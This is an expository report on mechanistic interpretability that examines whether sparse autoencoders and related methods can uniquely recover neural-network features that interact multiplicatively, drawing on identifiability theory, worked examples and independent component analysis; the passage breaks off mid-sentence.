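# When interacting features in neural network activations can be uniquely recovered

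## Activations, dictionaries and what it means to recover a feature

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs, based on the numbers they compute along the way. Dictionary learning, one of its main tools, rewrites each internal state of a network as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers label these directions with words such as "French text" or "deception" and often treat them as the units the network computes with. Identifiability theory, a part of statistics, studies whether the data and the stated assumptions allow only one such list or several that fit equally well. This depends on how the underlying quantities combine. Most dictionary methods assume that they only add. If they also multiply, so that one quantity changes the effect of another, recovery becomes harder and the usual guarantees no longer apply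 directly.

### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers, called the activation, for each token position. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of the token "Canada", whose activation might be a sum of vectors for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". Each of these would be a latent feature, an underlying quantity $z_i$ that we assume helped produce the activation, whether or not any method finds it. A feature is active when $z_i$ is nonzero, and the set of active features is called the support.

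A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions. Large models have thousands of dimensions per layer but seem to represent millions of concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which features outnumber dimensions, so their directions overlap. *Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates the resulting interference with five features in a plane whose directions form a regular pentagon, with neighbouring directions 72° apart. When two neighbouring features are active at strength 1, a readout along the direction of either one returns 1 + cos 72°, or about 1.31, instead of 1, so the interference is about 0.31. Interference stays tolerable as long as few features are active at once, which is why sparsity is important to methods that assume superposition.

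The error from sharing dimensions also depends on the kind of readout. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) gives the example of two on-off features that share a single dimension, $x = z_1 - z_2$, each active independently with probability $p$. A readout that assigns positive values of $x$ to the first feature and negative values to the second is wrong only when both are active, which happens with probability $p^2$. The best linear readout explains only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. In another example, three feature directions lie in a plane at 120° to each other. If all three features are equally active, their vectors cancel and the activation is the same as for an input with no active features, so no readout can distinguish the two cases.

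According to *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), the idea of superposition arose in studies of word embeddings in 2016 and 2018, and a toy model demonstrated it in 2022. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) stresses that it remains a hypothesis for large language models. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things prompted much of this work, but they are weak evidence for superposition. If two features lie along two neuron axes and both are rotated by 45° in the same plane, each neuron responds to both features, even though the feature directions are still perpendicular and do not overlap.

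### Sparse autoencoders

If a layer carries more than $d$ features, classical methods such as principal component analysis cannot list them all, because they return at most $d$ directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can return more. It is a small network that researchers train on a large sample of activations, and it has two parts. The encoder turns an activation into a code,

$$\hat z = \sigma\big(W(x - b)\big),$$

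where $W$ is a learned matrix with $K$ rows, $b$ is a learned offset and $\sigma$ is a rule that sets most of the $K$ entries to zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation from the code:

$$\hat x = D\hat z + b.$$

The $K$ columns of $D$ are the atoms, and together they make up the dictionary. Hats mark what the SAE has learned, while $z$ without a hat stands for the latent features assumed to exist. Training adjusts $W$, $D$ and $b$ to make the squared error $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2$ small on average.

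Low reconstruction error does not guarantee a sparse code, because when $K$ is much larger than $d$, many dense codes reconstruct $x$ perfectly. The original method adds an L1 penalty to the training loss, equal to a constant times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. This penalty shrinks the coefficients as well as reducing how many are active, so the estimated strengths are too low. TopK avoids the penalty by keeping the $k$ largest entries for each activation and setting the rest to zero. BatchTopK keeps an average of $k$ entries per activation across a batch, so a complex activation can use more atoms than a simple one. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each atom. Researchers call the average number of active atoms per activation L0, and they have to choose either L0 itself or the penalty that determines it.

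The researcher also has to choose the dictionary size $K$. Shi and colleagues mention dictionaries of 16 million atoms for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 34 million for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, though only about 12 million of the latter were live. The size of a fitted dictionary doesn't measure how many features the network has, and many atoms in a large dictionary probably overlap.

### Features that multiply

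The SAE's decoder is additive: each atom contributes its own column times its coefficient, whatever else is active. To ask what happens when features interact, one needs a model of the activation with room for interactions. The simplest adds a term for each pair:

$$x = b_0 + \sum_i z_i d_i + \sum_{i<j} z_i z_j b_{ij} + \text{noise}.$$

Here $b_0$ is a constant offset, $d_i$ is the direction in which feature $i$ moves the activation when it acts alone ($d$ without a subscript is the number of dimensions), and $b_{ij}$ is the vector that features $i$ and $j$ contribute jointly. The noise term covers whatever the other terms miss. If every $b_{ij}$ is zero, the model has the same form as the SAE's decoder. A pair term is zero unless both its features are active, so an activation with 50 active features has at most 1,225 nonzero pair terms, out of about 128 million possible pairs for 16,000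 features. Triples could matter too, but the difficulties already arise with pairs.

*PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) describes an SAE variant with product terms in its decoder and gives the example of "Starbucks". Let $z_1$ be a "coffee" feature and $z_2$ a "star" feature. In an additive model, the two contribute $z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2$ to the activation at "Starbucks", which stays in the plane that $d_1$ and $d_2$ span. The pair term adds $z_1 z_2 b_{12}$, and $b_{12}$ can point out of that plane, perhaps toward a direction for brand names. The effect of "coffee" then depends on $z_2$. Raising $z_1$ by one unit moves the activation by $d_1 + z_2 b_{12}$, which is $d_1$ when "star" is absent and $d_1 + 2b_{12}$ when "star" has strength 2.

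Koromilas and colleagues argue that an additive dictionary can represent "Starbucks" in two ways, each with a drawback. It can give "Starbucks" its own atom, which hides the parts, or it can add "coffee" and "star", which looks the same as the two occurring together by chance. The first objection seems right. The second needs a qualification, because the pair term depends only on $z_1$ and $z_2$. If text about an astronomer's coffee break activates both features at the same token, $b_{12}$ appears there too. The product adds a new direction without a third atom, but it doesn't by itself distinguish a compound from a coincidence. It also may not represent an interaction at all, since "Starbucks" might be a third feature with its own direction that happens to be active when the other two are.

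### What counts as the same answer

In statistics, a parameter is identifiable if different values of it always give different distributions of the data. That standard is too strict for features, because some changes affect how features are written down but not what they represent. A "coffee" feature still represents coffee if the features are listed in another order. Doubling $z_1$ while halving $d_1$ and every $b_{1j}$ leaves every activation unchanged. A factor of −1 works the same way, unless the method requires nonnegative coefficients, as L1 and TopK autoencoders usually do. A more flexible decoder also allows $z_1$ to be replaced by any one-to-one function of $z_1$ alone, such as its cube, just as loudness can be recorded in decibels instead of pressure. In the pair model, once zero means "inactive", only constant factors preserve the model's form.

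Mixing is another matter. Leave out the pair term for a moment and define two new quantities, $u_1 = z_1 + z_2$ and $u_2 = z_1 - z_2$. Then

$$z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 = u_1\,\frac{d_1+d_2}{2} + u_2\,\frac{d_1-d_2}{2}.$$

Both sides give the same activation for every input, so we can't use reconstruction error to choose between them. But "coffee" alone turns on both $u_1$ and $u_2$, and editing $u_1$ changes both "coffee" and "star", so a label such as "coffee" would be wrong for either quantity.

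Features are therefore identifiable when the data and the assumptions exclude every mixture and leave only the harmless changes. Much of this depends on the assumptions. Sparsity favors the original description over the mixture above, because an input with only "coffee" needs one nonzero coefficient in the original and two in the mixture. Assuming independence can also exclude mixtures. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) restates Pierre Comon's classical 1994 result on linear independent component analysis. If independent sources, at most one Gaussian, mix linearly and without noise, then any linear decomposition into independent components returns the same sources up to order and scale. The theorem does not guarantee this for data generated in other ways.

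### Agreement, truth and use

When researchers ask whether an SAE has found "the" features of a network, they may be asking whether a second training run would give the same dictionary, whether the dictionary matches the latent features that generated the activations, or whether the network relies on those features to compute its output.

Nelson and colleagues define agreement and truth precisely, as statistical and structural identifiability. A method is statistically identifiable if, with unlimited data, any two minimisers of its training loss yield the same representation, up to the harmless changes and a tolerance $\epsilon$. It is structurally identifiable if every minimiser comes within $\epsilon$ of the quantities that generated the data, up to the same harmless changes. Researchers can test agreement by training twice and comparing the results. Truth is harder to test in a real network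 because nobody has a list of the generating features to compare with. The definition also assumes that such a list exists.

If two training runs both recover the true features, they must agree with each other. Suppose each run produces codes within $\epsilon$ of the true features after some reordering and flipping of signs. Those operations preserve distances, so the two runs' codes lie within $2\epsilon$ of each other after alignment. Runs that differ by more cannot both be this accurate. For this reason, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, call agreement between runs a "pre-requisite" for finding any ground truth. They require it of the codes as well as the atoms, since two SAEs can share a dictionary and still encode the same activation differently. Trained SAEs often fall short of this, since changing the random seed can change part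 of the dictionary.

Agreement does not imply truth, however. If several people use least squares to fit a straight line to points on the curve $y = x^2$, with $x$ spread evenly between 0 and 1, they will all get $y = x - 1/6$ given enough data, even though the curve is not a line.

The same thing can happen with a dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use a small example with two perpendicular features of strength 1, called "coffee" and "star" here. In 40% of inputs "coffee" occurs alone, in 40% both occur, and in the rest neither does. The SAE has two atoms, but only one may be active at a time. The correct dictionary, with one atom per feature, misses a feature whenever both occur, so its average squared error is 0.4. A dictionary with one atom for "coffee" and one for "coffee plus star" has no error. No other pair of directions achieves this, so every run that reaches the minimum will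 return this dictionary, even though it has no atom for "star" alone.

In this example "star" never occurs alone, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same preference in a less restricted setting. They generated activations from 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average, and trained an SAE that could use only 5 atoms per input. Its mean squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary under the same limit. In a smaller experiment, they started training at the correct dictionary, and training moved it away, mixing into each atom some of the features that correlated with it. They also prove that when the limit is below the true number of active features, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the loss. Training with more seeds would not necessarily expose the error, because its direction comes from correlations in the data, which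 every seed shares.

Agreement between runs can also come from how the comparison is set up. Shi and colleagues describe a type of SAE whose reported stability came from a shared, deterministic starting point, so the distance between runs was zero before training began. With independent starting points, the advantage disappeared. Agreement is therefore weak evidence unless the runs start independently.

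Comparing dictionaries cannot establish whether the network uses a feature. Testing that requires removing or changing the feature and measuring the effect on the output. In one experiment that Shi and colleagues recount, removing a single neuron that detects French text raised the loss by 8% in a network with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. A neuron can therefore detect French reliably and still have little effect on the output. Conversely, if a later layer reads the direction $b_{12}$, an atom along $b_{12}$ will affect the output even if "Starbucks" is not a feature in its own right and arises only as the product of two others.

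## One set of activations, several exact decompositions

The pair model allows features to interact, but it is often impossible to tell from the activations alone whether they do. The examples below have two features and no noise. Each description fits the activations exactly, so poor fitting can't explain why the descriptions differ. Calculations without a cited source are the report's own.

### An interaction that disappears into the code

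Suppose "coffee" changes how strongly "star" registers, without adding a new direction:

$$x = z_1 d_1 + z_2(1+z_1)\,d_2.$$

This is the pair model with $b_{12} = d_2$ and no offset. The factor $1+z_1$ is a gain on the second feature. An additive dictionary with atoms $d_1$ and $d_2$ rebuilds every activation with the code $\hat z_1 = z_1$ and $\hat z_2 = z_2(1+z_1)$. For $z = (2, 3)$, the activation is $2d_1 + 9d_2$ and the code is $(2, 9)$.

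If the features are never negative, the gain is at least 1, so $\hat z_2$ is nonzero exactly when $z_2$ is. The dictionary then has the right directions and the right support for every input, so someone who labels atoms by the texts that activate them will choose the right labels. Only the strength of "star" is wrong, at 9 instead of 3. If someone edits the activation by subtracting the "coffee" atom's contribution, the result is $9d_2$, but the same input without "coffee" would have given $3d_2$.

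The same thing happens whenever $b_{12}$ lies in the plane of $d_1$ and $d_2$. If $b_{12} = \alpha d_1 + \beta d_2$, the codes $z_1 + \alpha z_1z_2$ and $z_2 + \beta z_1z_2$ are exact, and the supports still match if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are not negative. Because of the gain, $\hat z_2$ tends to be larger when $\hat z_1$ is. But two additive features with correlated strengths would produce the same correlation, so it is evidence of an interaction only if the true strengths are independent.

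### A product that adds a direction

If $b_{12}$ points out of the plane, two fixed directions are no longer enough. With $d_1$, $d_2$ and $b_{12}$ as the three coordinate axes, the activation is

$$x = (z_1,\; z_2,\; z_1z_2).$$

The same activations can be described exactly as a pair of features that multiply, or as a sum of three atoms, one along each axis. The third atom, labeled the correction atom in the table below, always has a strength equal to the product of the other two atoms' strengths, so it is active only when both of them are.

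A rotated pair of features also works. Let $u = (z_1+z_2)/2$ and $v = (z_1-z_2)/2$. Then $z_1 = u+v$, $z_2 = u-v$ and $z_1z_2 = u^2-v^2$, so

$$x = (u+v,\; u-v,\; u^2-v^2) = (u,\,u,\,u^2) + (v,\,-v,\,-v^2).$$

This decoder has one term for each feature, so it is additive too. It is more flexible than an SAE's decoder because each term follows a curve instead of a fixed direction.

For $z = (2,1)$, the activation is $(2,1,2)$. The multiplying pair gives $2d_1 + d_2 + 2b_{12}$, and the three-atom dictionary gives the same sum with the code $(2,1,2)$. The rotated pair has $u = 1.5$ and $v = 0.5$. Its two terms, $(1.5,\,1.5,\,2.25)$ and $(0.5,\,-0.5,\,-0.25)$, also add up to $(2,1,2)$.

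Whether the features interact therefore depends on which quantities one takes to be the features. A common test is the mixed second derivative of the decoder, which *Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen et al., 2024) uses to define orders of interaction. For the same activations, this derivative is $(0,0,1)$ with respect to $z_1$ and $z_2$ but zero with respect to $u$ and $v$.

### Where zero lies

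In the pair model, $d_2$ is the effect of "star" when "coffee" is zero, so it depends on where zero lies. Let $z_1 = w_1 + c$ for some constant $c$. Then

$$z_1d_1 + z_2d_2 + z_1z_2b_{12} = c\,d_1 + w_1d_1 + z_2(d_2 + c\,b_{12}) + w_1z_2b_{12}.$$

The interaction vector is still $b_{12}$, but part of the interaction has moved into the main effect of "star", whose direction is now $d_2 + c\,b_{12}$. In the example with $z = (2,1)$, the interaction term originally contributes $(0,0,2)$. After a shift of $c = 2$, $w_1$ is zero, so the interaction term contributes nothing, and "star" contributes $(0,1,2)$ instead of $(0,1,0)$. How much of an activation comes from the interaction therefore depends on the choice of zero point.

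For rare features, sparsity determines where to place zero. If "coffee" has strength 1 in 5% of inputs and is off in the rest, subtracting 1 makes it nonzero in 95% of inputs. The placement is less clear for a quantity such as sentiment, which has no obvious "off" value. Placing zero at the average of $z_1$ would be reasonable there, and $d_2 + c\,b_{12}$ would then be the effect of "star" at that average.

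### Which description has the fewest active terms

Sparsity also helps to choose among the descriptions of $x = (z_1, z_2, z_1z_2)$. Suppose each feature is independently on (1) with probability $p = 0.05$ and otherwise off (0). Exactly one feature is on in 9.5% of inputs, and both are on in 0.25%. Restricting the features to these values allows another exact description, which keeps an atom for each feature alone but adds a composed atom along $(1,1,1)$ that replaces both when the features occur together.

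| Description | Active terms when one feature is on | Active terms when both are on | Expected number |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Multiplying pair | 1 | 2 | 0.1000 |
| Rotated pair | 2 | 1 | 0.1925 |
| Three atoms, with a correction atom | 1 | 3 | 0.1025 |
| Three atoms, with a composed atom | 1 | 1 | 0.0975 |

The count for the multiplying pair omits the product because the two coefficients determine it. When both features are on, the rotated pair has only one active term, because equal strengths make $v$ zero. If the strengths varied, both terms would usually be active, and the expected number of active terms would be about 0.195. Either way, the rotation nearly doubles the count, so a preference for sparse codes rules it out.

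The same preference favors the composed atom over the true pair. An SAE has no product term, so it can't use the multiplying pair. It can either add a correction atom to the true pair, with an expected 0.1025 active atoms, or use the composed atom, with 0.0975. The gap is $2p^2$. If the features only added, the true pair would need no correction atom and the gap would be $p^2$, so the interaction doubles the composed atom's advantage. The advantage also grows when the features occur together more often than by chance. If each feature is still on 5% of the time but half of its occurrences coincide with the other's, the expected number of active atoms is 0.125 with the correction atom and 0.075 with the composed atom.

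Limiting the size of the dictionary can prevent an SAE from learning atoms for combinations of purely additive features. *A is for Absorption* (2024) describes a toy experiment with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, one active in 25% of inputs and the others in 5% each. When the features fired independently, an SAE with four atoms recovered all four, which left no atom for a combination. When one feature fired only alongside another, however, the SAE merged them, an error called absorption. In the interacting example, a size limit does not rule out the composed atom, because the dictionary has three atoms whether it includes that atom or the correction atom.

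Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give an example that favors separate atoms over a composed one. A person who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day invents the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree on its own, that person would need a second word, "nosidewalk", and would have been better off with "tree" and "sidewalk". This is a good argument against replacing the parts with a composed atom, but it is weaker when the dictionary has room for "tree", "sidewalk" and "sidewalktree".

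Variation in strength is a better safeguard against composed atoms. With strengths $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$, the activations are $(2,1,2)$ and $(1,2,2)$, which are not multiples of each other, so no single composed atom can rebuild both. Peng and colleagues prove a general result for additive dictionaries whose sparse combinations stay distinguishable. If each allowed combination of features occurs with sufficiently varied strengths, no exact dictionary has a smaller maximum number of active atoms than the true one, and any exact dictionary with fewer atoms than the true one has a maximum at least twice as large. On/off features don't meet the condition, because each combination gives only one activation. The theorem also compares additive dictionaries only with each other, so it can't be used to choose between a multiplying pair and a correction atom.

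Most of these comparisons count active terms, but the L1 penalty measures their total strength, so it can rank the decompositions differently. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy* reports an experiment in which every input had one of two "x" features and one of two "y" features. A small network compressed the inputs into a plane and stored the two x features in opposite directions along one axis, and the two y features likewise along the other. When the feature strengths were independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the SAEs almost always learned the four diagonals, one for each combination of an x and a y feature.

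The L1 penalty can explain this result, but the number of active terms can't, because nearly every point in that experiment needs two terms with either axis atoms or diagonal atoms. For a point with strengths $a$ and $b$, the penalty is $a+b$ with unit-length axis atoms and $\sqrt2\max(a,b)$ with diagonal atoms. The averages are 1 and about 0.94, respectively. Adding inputs with only one active feature would favor the axis atoms, since the penalty for such an input is $a$ with axis atoms and $\sqrt2\,a$ with diagonal ones. The axis atoms have the lower average penalty once these inputs make up more than about 22% of the data.

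When the x and y strengths are independent, the activations contain information about the original axes. The two coordinates are then independent and not Gaussian, so by Comon's theorem linear independent component analysis would recover the axes. The L1 penalty doesn't use this information. One commenter on the experiment argued that the activations contain no such information, so the diagonals are as good an answer as any. That argument is more plausible for another version of the experiment, where the x and y strengths were always equal and every activation lay on a diagonal.

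### Composition and superposition

*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) distinguishes composition from superposition, which is related to the choice between separate features and composed atoms. Its example, borrowed from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe, is a set of neurons that represent colored shapes. A "local" code has one neuron for each pair, such as "red circle". A compositional code has separate neurons for colors and shapes, and represents a red circle by turning on the neurons for "red" and "circle". A dense code gives each pair its own pattern across a few shared neurons, much as four bits can represent 16 numbers. The dense code uses superposition, but its features are color-shape pairs, as in the local code.

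Olah argues that composition and superposition compete for the same space. If $n$ features can occur in any combination, the network has to distinguish exponentially many states, so $m$ bits can hold only $m$ such features. If features never combine, $m$ bits can hold exponentially many. Sparse features fall in between. They do combine, but most combinations are rare, so the network can use the space those combinations would need to represent other features.

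With a local code, a later neuron can respond to black circles and white triangles, but not to white circles or black triangles, by taking a weighted sum of its inputs. No weighted sum with a threshold can do this using only one on/off feature for "black" ($z_1$) and one for "circle" ($z_2$). When the product $z_1z_2$ is also available, the sum $1 - z_1 - z_2 + 2z_1z_2$ equals 1 for the wanted pairs and 0 for the others. This helps to explain why a network might compute products.

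For on/off features, though, adding the product removes the difference between the two codes as far as linear readouts are concerned. From $x = (z_1, z_2, z_1z_2)$ one can compute

$$(z_1 - z_1z_2,\;\; z_2 - z_1z_2,\;\; z_1z_2),$$

whose entries indicate "only the first", "only the second" and "both". This is a local code for the three nonzero states, and an invertible linear map connects it to $x$. The same activations are therefore a compositional code with a product and a local code in different coordinates.

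A linear probe, a classifier trained to read a property from activations, can't show which description is right. Olah points out that a probe for "red" would succeed on the local code of colored shapes, even though it seems wrong to say that this code has a "red" feature. Products are one alternative to addition, and *Relational Composition* (2024) discusses another, "ID" vectors that bind items together by reference. These could produce features with no interpretation in terms of the input.

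### Forbidding squared terms

Sparsity excludes the rotated pair when features are rare. Allowing the decoder to multiply different features but not to square any of them can exclude the pair however often the features occur, as long as they vary continuously.

The activations $x = (z_1, z_2, z_1z_2)$ lie on a saddle-shaped surface, $x_3 = x_1x_2$. If $z_2$ stays constant while $z_1$ changes, the activation moves along a straight line, and the same is true with the roles reversed. The surface contains no other straight lines. To see why, start at a point on it and move in the direction $(a,b,c)$. The path stays on the surface only if

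$$(x_1+ta)(x_2+tb) = x_3+tc \quad\text{for every } t.$$

The left side contains $ab\,t^2$ and the right side has no $t^2$ term, so $a$ or $b$ must be zero. Therefore, only one of the two features changes along any straight line on the surface.

Suppose another pair of features, $w_1$ and $w_2$, produces the same surface without squared terms. Changing $w_1$ with $w_2$ constant moves the activation along a straight line, so it changes only $z_1$ or only $z_2$. It must change the same one for every value of $w_2$, because the line's direction depends linearly on $w_2$ and so can't switch from one family of lines to the other. If $w_1$ changes $z_1$, then $w_2$ must change $z_2$, since otherwise the new pair couldn't cover the surface. Without squared terms, each old feature and its new counterpart can differ only in scale and shift, so the features are identifiable up to order, scale and shift.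 The rotated pair is ruled out because changing $u$ with $v$ constant traces a parabola.

In *Matrix Factorization for Bilinear Blind Source Separation*, Deville proves an algebraic uniqueness result for two sources without assuming that they are independent, sparse or nonnegative. An exact fit forces each candidate source to be a combination of $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_1s_2$. Multiplying two such candidates usually produces terms like $s_1^2$, which the model can't contain. Requiring the coefficients of these terms to be zero leaves only the original sources, up to order and scale. The sources can't be shifted by a constant because the model has no constant offset. The proof requires eight products, from $s_1$ up to $s_1^2s_2^2$, to be linearly independent.

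On/off features violate that condition, since $s^2 = s$ reduces the eight products to three, and uniqueness fails as well. Let $w$ be 1 when exactly one of "coffee" and "star" is on, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$x = z_1(1,1,1) + w(0,1,0) + z_1w(0,-2,-1)$$

gives the correct activation in all four cases, with two on/off features, one product and no squares. If the zero activation means that both features are off, there are three such pairs, one for each choice of the nonzero activation that counts as "both on". The expected number of active features is 0.0975 plus the probability of the chosen activation. That is 0.1 for the true pair and 0.145 for the other two. Among decoders of this form, then, sparsity does select the true pair, provided that the two features occur together less often than either occurs alone.

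Uniqueness among exact decompositions may help little when the fit is only approximate. Deville ran 100 simulations with two light-reflectance spectra as sources, each reduced to 10 samples, and started the fitting close to the true spectra. The relative reconstruction error fell below 1% in the runs shown, but the recovered sources could still be far from the true ones, even in the runs with the lowest error.

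The restriction may also be false. If a network used $u$ and $v$, each of which moves the activation along a curve, a method that forbids squared terms would still return $z_1$ and $z_2$, and the perfect fit to the activations would not reveal the error. The argument also does not apply directly to every decoder with products. In Koromilas and colleagues' PolySAE, the quadratic part of the decoder includes the product of each feature with itself, so it allows squared terms.

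### Bilinear models of images and speech

Models that are linear in each of two factors when the other stays constant have a longer history in perception research. Tenenbaum and Freeman (2000), in *Separating Style and Content with Bilinear Models*, used them because additive methods such as principal component analysis can't represent one factor changing the effect of another. In their model of face images, a vector $a$ describes the pose, a vector $b$ describes the person, and the image is

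$$y = \sum_{i,j} a_i b_j w_{ij},$$

where the $w_{ij}$ are basis images shared by all poses and people. For a given pose, the image is a linear function of the person, and for a given person it is a linear function of the pose.

A more flexible variant lets the basis vectors differ for each style. Tenenbaum and Freeman fitted it to 11 vowels spoken by eight people and tested it on seven new speakers. It identified 69.8% of the vowels correctly when the recordings were not grouped by speaker, and 75.8% when they were. The best earlier method they cite, which did not adapt to new speakers, reached 61.7%. Multiplicative structure can therefore help a model generalize to new combinations.

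These models were trained with labels for both factors, which an SAE lacks. The labels determine what counts as pose and what counts as person, but the individual coordinates within each factor are still not identifiable. One can replace $a$ with any invertible mixture of its entries and adjust the basis images to compensate, and every image stays the same. Choosing particular coordinates therefore requires a further criterion. Grimes and Rao (2005) applied sparse coding to the same bilinear form, with one set of coefficients for the object features in an image and another for the transformation applied to them.

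## What independence, context and next-token training can identify

Forbidding squared terms makes interacting features recoverable by restricting the decoder. Another approach leaves the decoder unrestricted and makes assumptions about the features instead. Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that the features are statistically independent, which is enough to recover them when the decoder is linear, but not when it can be any smooth function. Recovery with such a general decoder requires more information, such as the context of each activation or the next token.

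### Independent features and a linear decoder

By Comon's 1994 theorem, linear ICA recovers independent features from an invertible linear mixture $x = Az$ if at most one feature is Gaussian. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, traces the underlying mathematics to theorems by Darmois and Skitovich from 1953 and 1954.

With two features, the proof takes only a few lines. Give both features equal variance, and transform the activations linearly so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance too. Apart from order and sign, any other independent pair must then be a rotation of the true pair by some angle $\alpha$:

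$$w_1 = z_1\cos\alpha + z_2\sin\alpha, \qquad w_2 = -z_1\sin\alpha + z_2\cos\alpha.$$

If $w_1$ and $w_2$ are independent, the logarithm of their joint density is a function of $w_1$ plus a function of $w_2$, so its mixed second derivative is zero. In terms of the densities $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the true features, this derivative is

$$\sin\alpha\cos\alpha\,\big[(\log p_2)''(z_2) - (\log p_1)''(z_1)\big].$$

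This is zero everywhere only if $\alpha$ is a multiple of 90° or both second derivatives equal the same constant. In the first case, the rotation only reorders the features or flips their signs. In the second, the log densities are quadratic, so both features are Gaussian. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) proves the general case in a similar way for smooth densities. Gaussian features cannot be uniquely recovered, because two independent Gaussians with equal variance form a circular cloud that looks the same after any rotation.

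The theorem does not cover superposition. Forré proves a version that tolerates Gaussian noise, but it still requires the feature directions to be linearly independent, which is impossible when there are more features than dimensions. The theorem does not cover products either. In the earlier example $x = (z_1, z_2, z_1z_2)$, the third coordinate depends on the other two, so the activation is not a linear mixture of three independent features.

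### The Darmois construction

With an unrestricted decoder, independence no longer excludes mixtures. Darmois showed this in the 1950s with a construction that turns almost any data into independent quantities. For activations with two coordinates, it has two steps. Let $q_1$ be the fraction of all activations whose first coordinate is at most $x_1$. Then consider only the activations whose first coordinate equals $x_1$, and let $q_2$ be the fraction of these whose second coordinate is at most $x_2$:

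$$q_1 = P(X_1 \le x_1), \qquad q_2 = P(X_2 \le x_2 \mid X_1 = x_1).$$

Both quantities are percentiles, so each is uniform between 0 and 1. Since $q_2$ is uniform for every value of $x_1$, it is independent of $x_1$, and therefore of $q_1$, which depends only on $x_1$. If the density is positive everywhere, one can compute $x_1$ from $q_1$, and then $x_2$ from $x_1$ and $q_2$. This gives an exact decoder with two independent "features", whatever process generated the data.

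For example, let "coffee" and "star" have independent strengths with density $e^{-z}$ for $z \ge 0$, and let $x_1 = z_1 + z_2$ and $x_2 = z_1$. For a given total, $z_1$ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and that total. The construction therefore gives

$$q_1 = 1 - (1+x_1)e^{-x_1}, \qquad q_2 = \frac{z_1}{z_1+z_2}.$$

For strengths $(2,1)$, $q_1$ is about 0.80 and $q_2$ is about 0.67. Each depends on both "coffee" and "star". Linear ICA would return the original features, but if the decoder can be nonlinear, the total and the share of "coffee" are an equally good independent pair.

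This example also shows that independence can't determine whether features interact. Write $t = z_1+z_2$ for the total and $r = z_1/t$ for the share. Then

$$z_1d_1 + z_2d_2 = t\,d_2 + t\,r\,(d_1-d_2).$$

Each side has two independent features, which add on the left and multiply on the right, with interaction vector $d_1-d_2$. The argument about straight lines on a saddle doesn't help here, because $d_1-d_2$ lies in the plane spanned by $d_1$ and $d_2$.

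The construction can also start from $x_2$, or from any other smooth function of the activation, and this usually gives a different answer. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* that the construction produces independent quantities even if the true features were dependent. So finding independent components in a network's activations with a flexible method is no evidence that the network has independent features.

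### Infinitely many more solutions

Hyvärinen and Pajunen generalized the construction in 1999 and showed that there are infinitely many solutions. Since $q_1$ and $q_2$ are independent and uniform, the points $(q_1,q_2)$ are spread evenly over the unit square. Any smooth, invertible, area-preserving map of the square onto itself keeps them evenly spread, so the new coordinates are also independent and uniform.

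One such map rotates each point around the center of the square by an angle that depends on its distance from the center and shrinks smoothly to zero at distance ½. Each circle around the center turns as a whole, so areas stay the same. But each new coordinate of a point inside the largest circle usually depends on both old ones. Each choice of the angle function gives another solution.

Knowing how the strength of each feature is distributed wouldn't help. Gresele and colleagues describe a map that mixes the features but preserves these distributions. It converts each feature to a standard Gaussian by matching percentiles, rotates the Gaussians and then converts them back. With a 45° rotation, an input at the 50th percentile for one feature and the 90th for the other can end up at about the 82nd percentile for both. They add that no fixed distribution over the features is enough for identifiability,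 even one that allows the features to be dependent.

These arguments assume smooth densities, which exactly sparse features lack because each is zero with positive probability. When only one of two sparse features is active, the activation lies on a curve, and a new description can't freely mix the features there. But the rotation inside a circle can be applied only to inputs where both features are active. The new description then has the correct active features for each input, but their strengths are still mixed.

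Locatello and colleagues brought the problem to wide attention in machine learning in 2019. Many researchers were then training autoencoders on unlabeled images to find "disentangled" features, one for each factor of variation, such as an object's shape or position. Locatello and colleagues proved that for any independent prior with a density, some maps mix all the features yet leave the data distribution unchanged. In their experiments, the random seed and training settings often mattered more than the method. Later work on identifiability has therefore relied on side information or restrictions on the decoder.

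### Side information

Suppose every activation has an observed label $u$, such as the type of text it came from, and the features are independent given $u$. The features' distributions change with $u$, but the decoder stays the same. Another set of features is then acceptable only if its features are independent of each other for every value of $u$.

In the example with the total and the share, this can make the difference. Let the strengths of "coffee" and "star" have densities $\lambda_1e^{-\lambda_1z_1}$ and $\lambda_2e^{-\lambda_2z_2}$, where the rates $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ depend on $u$. The joint density of total and share is

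$$\lambda_1\lambda_2\,t\,\exp\!\big(-t\,[\lambda_1r+\lambda_2(1-r)]\big).$$

This separates into a function of $t$ and a function of $r$ only if the two rates are equal. If "coffee" is stronger in restaurant reviews and "star" is not, the total and the share are dependent in those reviews, which rules out this pair. But if each type of text changed both rates by the same factor, the total and the share would remain independent in every type. The side information therefore has to change different features in different ways.

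Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2019), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, make this requirement exact. Let $\ell_i(z_i,u)$ be the log density of feature $i$ given $u$, with derivatives $\ell_i'$ and $\ell_i''$ with respect to $z_i$. For $n$ features, collect these into a vector of $2n$ numbers,

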